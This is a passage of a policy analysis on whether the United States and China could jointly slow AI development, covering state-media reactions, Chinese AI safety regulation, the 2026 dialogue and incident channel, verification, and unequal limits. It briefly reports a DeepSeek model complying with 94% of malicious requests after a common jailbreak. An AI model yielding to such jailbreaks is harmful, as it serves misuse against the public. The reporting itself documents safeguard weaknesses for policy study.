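Two days after Amodei's September essay, a Global Times editorial called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China (*China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). A later article in the newspaper, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), quoted experts who thought that Amodei and the officials who rejected his proposal both wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, said that AI companies "want others to slow down while they keep running".

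The Global Times is a tabloid owned by the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. It is a good guide to arguments the party is happy to see in print, but it is often more combative than official statements and does not set policy. The experts in this article work on telecoms and trade, not AI safety. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was vaguer. He warned that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would hamper AI governance, and in the remarks Qi reports he did not reject slower development.

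The experts had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay. Within three months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had held back some of their training, which counts against Ma's prediction that no company would really slow down.

China Daily, another state newspaper, accused the American companies of trying to slow China's progress and win favourable policies at home. But it also called for cooperation on risks that neither country can manage alone, and complained that Amodei's plan left China out. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the newspaper as saying that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

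State media also favor rankings that show China close behind. Qi uses Stanford's 2.7% gap to argue that American anxiety is justified. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says the gap has narrowed to two or three months. Opponents of a safety delay in Washington can quote both Qi and Zhang.

Chinese researchers who study AI risk often sound different. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, collected expert reactions to the AI talks the two governments agreed on in May 2026. One group warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead other countries towards an effective system of rules. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes a similar warning from an expert at a leading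 national security think tank, who also feared that AI would cause great powers to misjudge each other. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre, wants AI safety on the agenda of high-level talks with Washington.

Some of this work has official connections. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led a study proposing a UN-centred framework for frontier risks. They wrote it for a conference that China's internet regulator organises. Researchers who work with foreigners have a reason to stress common ground, but the party evidently tolerates both their views and those in the Global Times.

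### Restraints on Chinese developers

The Chinese government has delayed its own companies' AI products before. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, after the government had finished its rules for such services. Meanwhile, ChatGPT was spreading through much of the world. Officials worried mainly about political content, but they accepted a delay of over five months in a technology they considered strategic.

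Under those rules, companies must assess and register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. Most of the tests concern banned political content, discrimination, and violations of commercial or personal rights.

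The rules do not cover models that companies develop or use without offering them to the Chinese public. A laboratory could therefore use an unregistered model to help build the next one, the use that worries Amodei most.

Chinese regulators are paying more attention to what AI systems can do, not just what they can say, according to a Jewish World Review column that draws on Concordia AI's annual report. The column adds that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that China's standards agency and internet regulator have warned that AI may go beyond human control. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Beijing released an updated framework of AI risks in September 2026. Such a framework can help companies identify risks, but it does not by itself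 stop a release.

Chinese companies have made voluntary promises too. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. Z.ai had gone further in May 2024 at an international summit in Seoul, joining OpenAI, Anthropic and others in promising not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep severe risks below set thresholds. It does not appear to have published its thresholds. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, worked with Concordia AI to write a framework for managing severe risks, and Concordia staff also contributed to tests of more than 20 models in seven areas of risk, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*.

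The known safeguards are uneven. In the worst published example, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests after a common jailbreak. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that in early 2026 safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A slowdown would be meant to allow more time for work on preventing loss of control.

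Chinese companies rarely say when they finished training a model, so it is unclear how long they wait before releasing it. That makes it hard to check the suspicion that they test for less time than American companies, though start-ups that depend on new releases to raise money have little reason to wait.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, described them as constructive in *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), but they achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China treated the meeting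 largely as a way to stabilise relations, much as it had treated climate talks.

Trump and Xi agreed to try again at a government dialogue on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical sentences they published about these plans.

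| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but Beijing kept "AI" in its English text. Beijing may have agreed to the term only to be polite to Trump, who uses it for all AI. The difference would matter in a treaty, because researchers use "super intelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. Neither country's wording defines an incident. If OpenAI's agents attacked another American website, for example, Washington might see no need to tell Beijing.

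In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Shared testing methods could help both countries judge when a model needs a delay. But VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the incident channel was still not working in mid-November and that officials relied on contacting each other directly. Around the same time, Washington announced its rule on rented chips and the supply chain accord with nine partners, which was partly aimed at stopping the theft and smuggling of AI technology.

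Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi wanted the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump opposed international regulation in his speech to the summit.

Bessent announced the main result the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and that this had "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement goes beyond the promise Xi made with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and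 Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a written declaration in Shenzhen on nuclear war, according to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026).

Neither government appears to have announced since then that the incident channel has opened or that the dialogue met separately in November. They may count the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange. Nothing they have announced would slow AI development in either country.

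### What both governments would have to agree on

To slow down together, the two governments would need to agree on what to limit. They could cap the size of training runs, the abilities of new models, the speed at which companies add compute, or the use of AI to build better AI. Brookings and Tsinghua University have already produced a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). But officials may find it hard to turn such terms into limits. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution with both the skill to test models and authority over national security.

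The two governments would also need a way to catch cheating. Inspectors could start with data centres, because the largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check a developer's account of its work. Such methods would be less useful for detecting better algorithms, and both governments would worry about spying.

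The leading country can tolerate imperfect inspections. Suppose both countries pause AI development while the United States is seven months ahead, but China secretly continues at the pace the United States kept before the pause. If inspectors discover this after two months, the United States is still five months ahead. If the United States cheated for two months instead, China would be nine months behind. The country that is behind therefore has more reason to demand strict inspections, though it may also have more to hide.

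### Whether the side behind would accept

Whether China gains or loses depends on the kind of limit. The table applies four hypothetical limits to both countries, starting from an American lead of seven months.

| Limit on both countries | Effect on the gap | Appeal to China |
|---|---|---|
| No model better than today's best American one | China draws level in 7 months at the old American speed, or 14 at half that speed | High |
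| A 60-day wait before a new model may help build others | Little change | Moderate, since both sides become safer |
| Progress at half the old speed | America stays equally far ahead in ability, and China needs 14 months to cover the distance | Low |
| No additional computing power | America keeps about 16 times as much | Very low |

The argument that the follower gains from a slowdown is strongest for a fixed ceiling. China could catch up to the ceiling, make better chips in the meantime and keep spreading its existing models through its economy. China would also avoid permanent American dominance, the outcome the Global Times fears most. Even a limit that kept China second might appeal to Chinese leaders who thought the United States would otherwise pull further ahead.

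China could lose from the other kinds of limit, which could make its second place permanent. It would also have fewer new American models to learn from. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told The News International that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, and described AI as a "core sovereignty capability". Beijing has resisted talks on nuclear limits for a similar reason. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls three-way nuclear negotiations unfair and unrealistic because China has far fewer weapons than America or Russia.

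Weaker countries have accepted unequal limits when they got something in return. In 1922 Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. Japan could not have outbuilt the United States, and in return the two stronger powers promised not to build new fortifications at most of their western Pacific bases. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

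Chips are the obvious thing for Washington to offer China, but Carnegie thinks the United States should refuse any trade of chips for safety. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues for keeping export controls out of the talks altogether. It favors a modest exchange of technical practices, which is much easier to achieve but would not slow anyone down. Beijing has been discouraging its companies from buying the H200, so chips may be worth less to it than they were in 2024. An offer would probably have to include newer chips or chipmaking tools, which would reduce the American lead.

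### Whether the United States could act alone

Some people, including the writer Alberto, think America can slow down on its own, and the numbers support this for delays of a few months. Acting alone would also weaken the Chinese argument that American companies only want others to stop, particularly if Washington did not tighten chip controls at the same time. But Washington could not count on Beijing to slow down too.

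The history of biological weapons gives reason for both hope and caution. President Nixon gave up America's offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Nixon could accept that risk because the United States still had nuclear weapons and his advisers saw little military use for biological ones. American leaders think AI is far more useful, so they are less likely to give up much of their lead on trust.
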